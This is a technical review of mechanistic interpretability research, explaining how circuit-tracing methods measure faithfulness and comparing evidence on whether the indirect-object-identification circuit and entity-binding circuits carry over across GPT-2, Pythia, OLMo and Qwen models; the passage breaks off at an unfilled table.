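# Tracing Circuits in Language Models: How Much They Explain and Whether They Carry Over Between Models

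## What a circuit is and how coverage is measured

Circuit-level attribution is a family of methods for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number inside it, but there are millions or billions of them, all unlabeled. Circuit-level attribution traces an output back through the internal parts that contributed to it and presents the result as a graph of causes. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to turn trained networks back into algorithms that people can follow.

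Some of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that faithful circuits may reveal reasoning steps that do not appear in a model's output, which would make the model easier to oversee. To be useful for oversight, a circuit has to account for most of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the explanation has to hold beyond the prompts used to find it.

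### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Circuit researchers mostly use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's vector. Every layer adds its output to this sum, and that output stays available to all later layers unless a layer in between cancels it by adding the negative.

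A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Each head does two separable jobs. One is to compare the current position with the earlier ones and give each a weight; these weights are the attention pattern. The other is to determine what information to copy from the positions with high weight. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and then add a vector that makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the copying is much simpler to analyse if one records the attention patterns in a first run and holds them fixed in a second. Several later tracing methods use this shortcut. They can explain what a head copied, but not why it gave some positions more weight than others.

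The other part of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Circuit studies often measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer ("Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("John"). A logit difference of 4.0 means the model assigns the right answer about 55 times the probability of the wrong one.

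### Circuits and ablation

Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any part is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are the parts and each edge is one node's contribution to a later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and is the model circuit researchers have studied most. A circuit is a small set of these nodes and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers in a component-level circuit, and finer units, such as single neurons, in a feature-level circuit.

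The usual way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which replaces the activity of some part of the model with an uninformative value and measures the effect on the output. The simplest value is zero, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results with it. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the usual average. The paper instead uses mean ablation, which replaces the part's activity with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever stays constant.

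Activation patching takes the substitute value from a run on a different prompt. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the clean prompt with one head's output copied from the corrupted run. If the preference for "are" drops, that head carried information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If nothing changes, either the head was irrelevant to that distinction or another part of the model compensated.

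The pair of prompts therefore determines what the circuit explains. Anything the prompts share, such as the fact that a verb should come next, survives the patch and is left out of the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The only useful information on one of its edges is the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Patching from another prompt preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge is left out. The two methods give different circuits for the same model and prompts, and each circuit is correct for the method used.

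### Task faithfulness and residual performance

Task faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Write m for the performance measure, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. The standard formula, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compares the circuit alone with the full model and with a model in which every part is ablated:

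task faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

Residual performance has the same form, but it describes the model after ablation of the circuit itself:

residual performance = [m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3. Task faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If ablating the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.85, residual performance is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and residual performance is 0. Even with a faithfulness of 0.8, the circuit's logit difference of 3.3 corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1, half those of the full model. Scores can also fall below 0, or exceed 1 when the circuit does better alone than inside the full model.

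Some papers calculate the percentage differently. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, which would give 0.83 instead of 0.8 in the example.

Faithfulness can be perfect even when residual performance shows that a circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1, but residual performance will stay high when that circuit is removed because the other still works. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the same point about faithfulness in general and adds a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. With the same baseline, kill is 1 minus residual performance, or 0.9 in the earlier example.

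Many papers call residual performance "completeness", but others use that word differently. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task. They test this by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word the same way. Arora and colleagues and *RelP* (2025) use it for the performance that remains without the circuit, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. Because high completeness is good under the first definition and bad under the second, this report uses the term "residual performance", for which lower is always better. Similarly, it uses "task faithfulness" to distinguish that measure from mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns whether changes inside the model have the effects that the explanation predicts.

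A circuit with a higher faithfulness score is not always better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size produced by the same discovery method from different random seeds, and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. In one group of such pairs, tested with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

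### How researchers find the edges

The direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge in turn and keep those that matter. For GPT-2 small that means tens of thousands of runs, and larger models have far more edges, each of which costs more to test. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. It relies on gradients, which describe how steeply the output changes as some internal quantity changes. Let a be the output of the node where an edge starts, on the clean prompt, and a′ its output on the corrupted prompt. Let g be the gradient of the loss (here, the performance measure with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of the node where the edge ends. Then:

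EAP score = (a′ − a) · g

Computing this score for every edge at once takes two forward runs and one backward run through the model, but the method assumes that the slope at the clean prompt stays the same all the way to the corrupted one.

That assumption can fail badly. Take a quantity that raises performance until it reaches 1 and has no further effect after that. If it stands at 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers performance by 1. But the slope at 3 is flat, so EAP gives a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which input words matter. They run the model on several blends of the two prompts' token vectors, in steps from corrupted to clean, and average the slopes:

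EAP-IG score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

They use five steps. If the quantity in the example moves evenly with the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the sloping part, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 0.6. This is still below the true value of 1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

To find a circuit, researchers typically score every edge on each prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the edges with the largest scores. Hanna and colleagues ignored the sign when ranking, because an edge that works against the right answer is also part of the mechanism. They built the circuit with a greedy search, which gave more faithful results than taking the top-ranked edges, and pruned any node with no incoming or no outgoing edges. They aimed for 1–2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Rai,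 Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, put the usual target at 0.8 or more. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, applying EAP-IG to four open-weight models and selecting the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. When a study selects its circuit to meet a threshold, a faithfulness just above that threshold is expected, so the circuit's size and its performance on prompts not used in the search are more informative.

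Hanna and colleagues found that on subject-verb agreement, EAP produced completely unfaithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided the problem. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, both estimation methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8. Exact patching does not always do best, because it tests each edge by itself, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are patched at once.

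Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, to compare such methods across circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its scores measures how far faithfulness is from 1 over that range, so 0 is best, and random circuits get about 0.7. EAP-IG did best on average. It scored 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, but a worse 0.22 on the harder of two sets of school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta about seventy times larger. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that followed. The entrants mostly matched or improved on these results, for instance by averaging edge scores from several methods or discarding edges whose score changed sign from one sample of prompts to another.

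### From components to features

Early circuits used attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, but an MLP layer does many things, so learning that one matters explains little. Single neurons are a finer unit, but many of them fire on unrelated inputs. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream must be crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Researchers therefore began to train a second, sparse model to rewrite the network's activity as a sum of a few features, each meant to stand for one concept. Marks and colleagues did this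 with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and human raters found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. An error term holds whatever the features miss, which in their case was 1–15% of the variance. Later work uses transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes. Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons needed replacing.

### Coverage and generalisation

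"How much a circuit explains" can mean different things. One is how much of the computation that produced a particular word on a single prompt appears in the graph. This measure suits attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time and represent the unexplained remainder as error nodes. A graph that scores well on this measure may still explain nothing about the model's computation on another prompt.

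Another kind of coverage is across the examples of one task. Task faithfulness is normally an average, which can hide errors on individual prompts. A circuit that scores 1.4 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half averages 0.8, although it doesn't match the model on either half. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, which matched GPT-2 small on average but missed on many individual prompts.

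Coverage of the range of things a model does is by far the hardest kind to establish. *MIB* has four tasks for circuits, and Mueller and colleagues concentrate on models that get at least 75% of a task right. Hanna and colleagues likewise chose tasks that GPT-2 small can do. These choices are sensible, since a model that cannot do a task has no mechanism for it, but they mean that most known circuits describe what models do well rather than their mistakes. Marks and colleagues covered the most behaviours, using clustering to pick out thousands automatically and building a circuit for each. But nobody has a full list of a language model's behaviours, so the share that these circuits cover is unknown.

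Whether a circuit generalises also depends on what it is tested on. The mildest test uses new prompts of the same form, such as the same sentences with unfamiliar names. A harder test rewords the task. Rai and colleagues took 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. Researchers can also test a circuit on a different task. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems") reached a faithfulness of 0.61 at naming the country that a capital belongs to, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Counting shared nodes could not have revealed this difference, because the overlap is the same in both directions.

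Training starts from random weights, so retraining a model with the same design and data can put the same function in a different attention head. To check whether a circuit carries over to a retrained copy, researchers have to search again and compare what the parts do, rather than just test the old list of edges. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights and leaves every part in its original position, so researchers can test the old circuit directly in a fine-tuned model.

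Models of different sizes or designs don't even have the same list of parts. The algorithm might still carry over, or a recognisable type of head, or only the method used to find the circuit, and these are claims of very different strength. EAP-IG runs on all four of the models in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which shows that the method carries over. Showing that two models share a mechanism takes separate evidence about what the parts do in each.

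## Indirect object identification, from GPT-2 to other models

The best-known circuit in a language model handles sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The subject's name appears twice, so a model can solve the task by finding the name that appears only once.

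Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model ranked the right name above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. A study that counts how often the right name is the model's top choice will therefore report a lower figure than one that only compares the two names.

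### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from that head to the logits. This separates heads that affect the logits directly from those that act through other heads. They looked first for heads with a direct effect, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

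When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend mostly to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two other classes of heads work together to provide the same information. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads have already recorded that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", induction heads use that record to attend to "went". Induction heads normally use this lookup to predict that "went" will follow again, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat.

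The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the pointer to the last word. Their output changes what the next class, the name-mover heads, attend to, steering them away from the name "John" and from the position of the first "John". The position matters more. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the position caused at least 88% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the name and keeping its position caused less than 8%.

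With "John" suppressed, the three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They do this for names in general, placing a given name among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit also includes two negative name-mover heads, which attend to the same names but lower their logits, so they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the penalty when the model is wrong. The researchers found eight backup name-mover heads when they removed all three name-movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads had taken over the copying. The suggested cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that can do without any one of them, but nobody has confirmed this for the circuit.

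### How much of the behaviour the circuit covers

With every other head ablated, the circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. That figure covers only attention, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

The 87% is also weak evidence that these are the right 26 heads. A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The paper also tests completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and comparing their logit differences. The 26-head circuit did better than the simpler one on this test when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed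 by 3.09, almost as much as the intact model's entire logit difference.

Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later applied a stricter test. The usual test keeps each head in the circuit and all its inputs from the rest of the circuit. Variengien kept only the direct interactions between heads that are named in the explanation, plus a short list of permitted inputs. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a very large spread. Variengien thinks the published circuit is probably among the best small descriptions available, and that many other paths also matter but nobody knows how to describe them briefly. The 26 heads therefore contain most of what attention contributes to the task, but the description of how they connect explains much less.

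The account correctly predicts some of the model's failures. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the indirect object ("Mary had a good day") in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%.

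A model need not solve the task this way. Adhikari (2025) trained tiny attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of IOI, and a model with one layer and two heads got every example right. With only one layer, the heads cannot form a chain in which some influence others. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found a few heads that acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

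### Pythia in 2024: different heads, same algorithm

The most thorough attempt to follow the circuit into other models was *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with 154 saved checkpoints per model, covering 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits at these checkpoints for four tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

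Individual heads did not always keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task held steady. Across the Pythia family, name-movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

To find out whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by hand and split it into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform S-inhibition heads, S-inhibition heads steer name-movers, and name-movers write the answer with the help of copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared. For each step they calculated a ratio:

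share of a step explained = (effect of ablating the named heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could act at that step)

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, even as heads joined and left it. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia-70M never learned the task.

The match with GPT-2 small was good but not exact. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though larger Pythia models do. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they lower the correct name's score, but help in Pythia, where they mostly lower the repeated name's score. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of nodes in the IOI circuit.

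The view in 2024 was that the algorithm stays stable even when different heads carry it out, and that researchers can learn something about a larger model from a circuit worked out in a small one. Tigges and colleagues had studied simple tasks in a single family of models that share a design and a training set, and they warned that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. With a ratio of 50%, much of the computation at a step could also remain unexplained.

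### Three other models in 2026

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different families: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMo 1B differs from Pythia in its design and training set. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through 8 of 64 sub-networks instead of one fixed MLP, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models preferred the correct name to the subject's name in at least 99.6% of 500 prompts.

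Xu picked heads by where they attend, rather than searching for circuits edge by edge. Xu then removed the chosen heads as a group by mean ablation and measured how often the model's top choice was still the right name. "Name-movers", for instance, were the five heads that most favoured the indirect object over the subject. As a control, Xu removed the same number of heads from the same layers, using ten different random draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation of the random draws in brackets where Xu reports them.

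| Model (accuracy before ablation) | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name-movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (90.4%) | −82 | −1 | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) |
| OLMo 1B (87.8%) | +6 | −3 | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) | +26 | −1 | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The main cause was therefore previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. The controls support most of this. The effect of S-inhibition heads in OLMo is nearly three standard deviations beyond that of random heads, and the effect of name-movers in OLMoE is more than three beyond it. The effect of name-movers in OLMo can't be distinguished from that of random heads.

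The largest drop in the table, 82 points when previous-token heads were removed from Pythia, has no ten-draw control. Removing the same heads did not hurt Pythia's performance on a task about comparing years, which suggests that the drop reflects more than general damage. But Xu did not trace where the output of these heads goes. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads matter because they feed induction heads, yet removing Pythia's induction heads hardly changed its accuracy, so the information probably takes another route.

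Xu ran the same procedure on three more tasks: completing a date range with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Across all four tasks and three models, Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations share the same main cause at a comparable strength. This isn't quite right, because previous-token heads were the main cause on the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points, about 41% of the starting accuracy in each case. The results do still vary overall. In Pythia, removing the five heads that looked most suited to the city task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of those five spent most of their attention on the first token of the text and apparently interfered with the task, so a head's attention pattern is weak evidence of its role.

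### How different are the three mechanisms?

Xu's results conflict with the 2024 picture most directly in Pythia, where Tigges and colleagues found name-movers doing much of the final step and Xu found that removing them slightly helped. Backup heads could reconcile these findings. There is strong evidence that name-movers copy the answer in GPT-2 small, yet removing all of them reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they would hardly count as a cause by Xu's test. Group ablation measures whether a model can perform the task without certain heads, not whether it normally uses them. Pythia 1B showed signs of such redundancy when Xu removed name-movers and S-inhibition heads together. Accuracy fell by 53 points, more than the sum of the separate effects, and the average logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, meaning that the subject now scored higher on average.

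The choice of measure also makes the models look less alike. Top-choice accuracy depends on both producing a name and choosing the right one. OLMoE's top choice was the right name only 58.6% of the time because on about 41% of prompts it was not a name. Removing the model's previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. Since the model already ranked the right name above the subject's name almost every time, the gain must have come from fewer top choices that were not names.

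Logit difference isolates the first ability, and removing S-inhibition heads from OLMoE cut that difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing these heads therefore did substantial damage in all three models, although the random-head figures for OLMoE cover only accuracy. The results are more alike across models than Xu's ranking of main causes suggests. However, some heads may be mislabeled, because Xu identified S-inhibition heads by their attention to the subject, and copy-suppression heads can show the same pattern. Copy-suppression heads act on the output directly instead of steering name-movers, and path patching would be needed to tell the two types apart.

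Xu also had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from the design, the training data or the random starting weights.

### Why the GPT-2 figures disagree

According to Xu, GPT-2 small cannot do the task. In Xu's results, the model, listed as "GPT-2 124M", ranks the right name above the wrong one in 57% of prompts, barely above chance, and ranks it as the top word in 13%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7% accuracy for the same model, also far above Xu's figures.

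The prompt format is unlikely to explain GPT-2's lower accuracy. Xu used one template where Wang and colleagues used 15, but that template is almost word for word the Mary and John sentence, with the two names in either order equally often. The same prompts gave accuracies near 90% in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, so the prompts themselves work. Xu chose names that are single tokens for the three larger models but does not mention checking them with GPT-2's tokenizer. Names that GPT-2 splits into several tokens could have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but hardly by 42 points.

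More probably, Xu tested a different model. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) also lists a "GPT-2 124M", but there the name refers to a model with GPT-2's design, trained from scratch on the FineWeb-10B web dataset using Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT code. Xu never specifies which weights the IOI paper used. If it used the FineWeb-trained ones, a labelling mistake led to both its statement about GPT-2 small and its suggestion that models need about a billion parameters to do IOI. Whichever weights Xu used, that suggestion conflicts with the working IOI circuit that Tigges and colleagues had already found in Pythia-160M. The mistake would not affect the comparison of the three larger models.

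### Retrained copies of one model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention heads differ between retrained copies of a model, using 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 copies of each 12-layer configuration, the size of GPT-2 small.

Each head in one copy was matched to the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention patterns on 100 prompts were most similar. A head's stability is the average score of its best matches across all the other copies, and a score of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same pattern. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. This dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable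 layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads are within that range, in the eighth and ninth of its twelve layers.

These scores may be too high, because the method takes the best match among several candidates, and any two heads that spend most of their attention on the first token will match well whatever else they do. But a low score doesn't prove that a function is missing, since another copy could divide the same work differently among its heads. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more similar across copies than the heads were, though they had to use a different similarity measure for it. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, a variant that steadily shrinks the weights in a separate step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models while barely changing how well those models predicted text.

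In a companion paper, Xu trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. All six learned to do it, but the method identified a different set of heads in each. In the first copy, the task depended on four heads in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer made no difference. In the second copy, the method identified four heads in the last two layers, and removing those from the first copy did nothing.

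In the reverse experiment, removing the first copy's four heads from the second copy cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%. The second copy therefore seems to use both groups of heads. It also handled longer gaps and distracting words better, getting 66% right against the first copy's 33%. Two copies are too few to show that the broader circuit was the reason, but they do show that models can do equally well on the training task and still differ on other inputs.

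Further training from existing weights changes a model's circuits much less than retraining from scratch does. After about half a billion more tokens of training on a different collection of web text, Xu's FineWeb model still had the same five induction heads. Tigges and colleagues did see heads change roles, but over far longer periods of training.

### Does the attention design matter?

Most of the models discussed so far use standard multi-head attention, where each head has its own queries (computed from the current position), keys (computed from earlier positions and matched against the queries) and values (the information the head copies). In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads, so some large models may be easier to interpret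 than small ones.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which use grouped queries. The models ranged from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the number of heads ablated, starting with the most important, before performance fell by 80%. For IOI, that number was 5, 2 and 3 in the Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and 1 in every Qwen model. The gap was wider on two other tasks. For induction on random tokens, the number was 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models and 2 to 6 in Qwen. For recall of facts that all models in a family got right, it was 50 to 135 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen.

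There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers show more concentrated circuits. In these Qwen models, removing a shared set of values disables the six or seven heads that rely on it, so one ablation is a larger intervention than in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI was in the first layer, and so was the one for factual recall. A part whose removal disrupts two unrelated tasks may be something the whole model depends on. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but the relevant comparison would be another first-layer head, because removing random heads from that layer can also do harm. In Xu's controls, removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo cut its accuracy at continuing sequences by 58 points on average.

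The IOI baselines are also strangely low. Venkatesh reports a logit difference of 0.41 for Pythia-1.4B, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the right name. Xu measured 4.00 for the slightly smaller Pythia 1B, and Tigges and colleagues found that all but the smallest Pythia models perform about equally well by the end of training. Venkatesh's sentences or scoring must therefore differ from theirs in some way, and an 80% drop in such a small preference is a weak test of a circuit. Finally, as Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention. Isolating the effect of attention would require two models that differ only in how their heads share keys and values.

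### What "the same circuit" can mean

These studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use different standards of sameness. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The two can do the same job (functional), appear at similar points in training (developmental), occupy similar places in the network (positional), interact with other parts in the same way (relational), or have similar structures in their weights (configurational). Trott tested this framework on previous-token heads in small Pythia models trained from several random seeds. The heads developed very similarly in every model, but their positions were much less consistent.

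The IOI circuit does not carry over between models under Trott's positional criterion, which counts circuits as the same only if they use the same heads. Heads change roles during a single training run, and retrained copies of a model do similar work in different places, so a list such as Wang and colleagues' 26 heads describes only one set of weights.

There is better evidence that models share the same types of head, which is the functional criterion. Name-movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads appear in both GPT-2 small and Pythia. Xu's companion paper found small groups of induction and previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE, and removing either group nearly eliminated each model's ability to continue a repeated pattern of random tokens. Model families differ in how much a given task depends on each type. Previous-token heads exist in all three models, but they are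 necessary for IOI only in Pythia.

Showing that two models run the same algorithm also requires showing that their parts are connected in the same way (Trott's relational criterion). Tigges and colleagues did this for IOI in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found three steps that broadly match those in GPT-2 small. Nobody has traced these connections in OLMo, OLMoE or Qwen2.5, where the published evidence comes from removing heads. Xu's results make a different algorithm plausible in those models but don't establish one. There is therefore good evidence that the IOI circuit's head types recur across models, but the evidence for a shared algorithm covers only GPT-2 small and Pythia. Even for those models, it applies only to sentences close to the original templates, since rewording a task can make a single model use a different circuit.

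## Entity binding and word copying: one task, several circuits

A circuit study usually starts with a few hundred prompts that the researchers regard as one task. Building a single circuit from them assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption on four tasks. Their main example was entity binding, which means tracking which things in a text belong together. A typical prompt states that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". The next word should be "key". The other tasks were IOI, addition ("10 + 50 =") and sequence completion, in which the model has to supply the next name in a repeating list.

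Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept the top 5% of edges. They skipped a task for any model that did it badly, so GPT-2 small has no results for boxes or addition.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

In Llama, the addition circuit had a task faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. Neither circuit explains the other task, so the model presumably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

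Rai and colleagues then mixed the two sets of prompts half and half and ran a single search. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Its edges suggest that the search mostly combined two different circuits, though the scores alone could easily lead a researcher to conclude that one mechanism does both jobs. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. There was plenty of room for both circuits, because 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

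An uneven mixture can also hide a second mechanism. In GPT-2 small, a search on 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence-completion prompts gave a circuit that did 88% as well on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone. Mixing doesn't always have this effect, though. With EAP, the cruder method of estimating edge scores, the circuit found on the mix of addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

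### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues looked for the same problem within a task, using the 136 pairs of task variants mentioned earlier. They built the pairs from 32 variants, which differed, for example, in the number of boxes, which box the question was about, or whether the boxes were labelled with letters or colours. They ran each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts, and counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table gives the results by task, with the three models combined.

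| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
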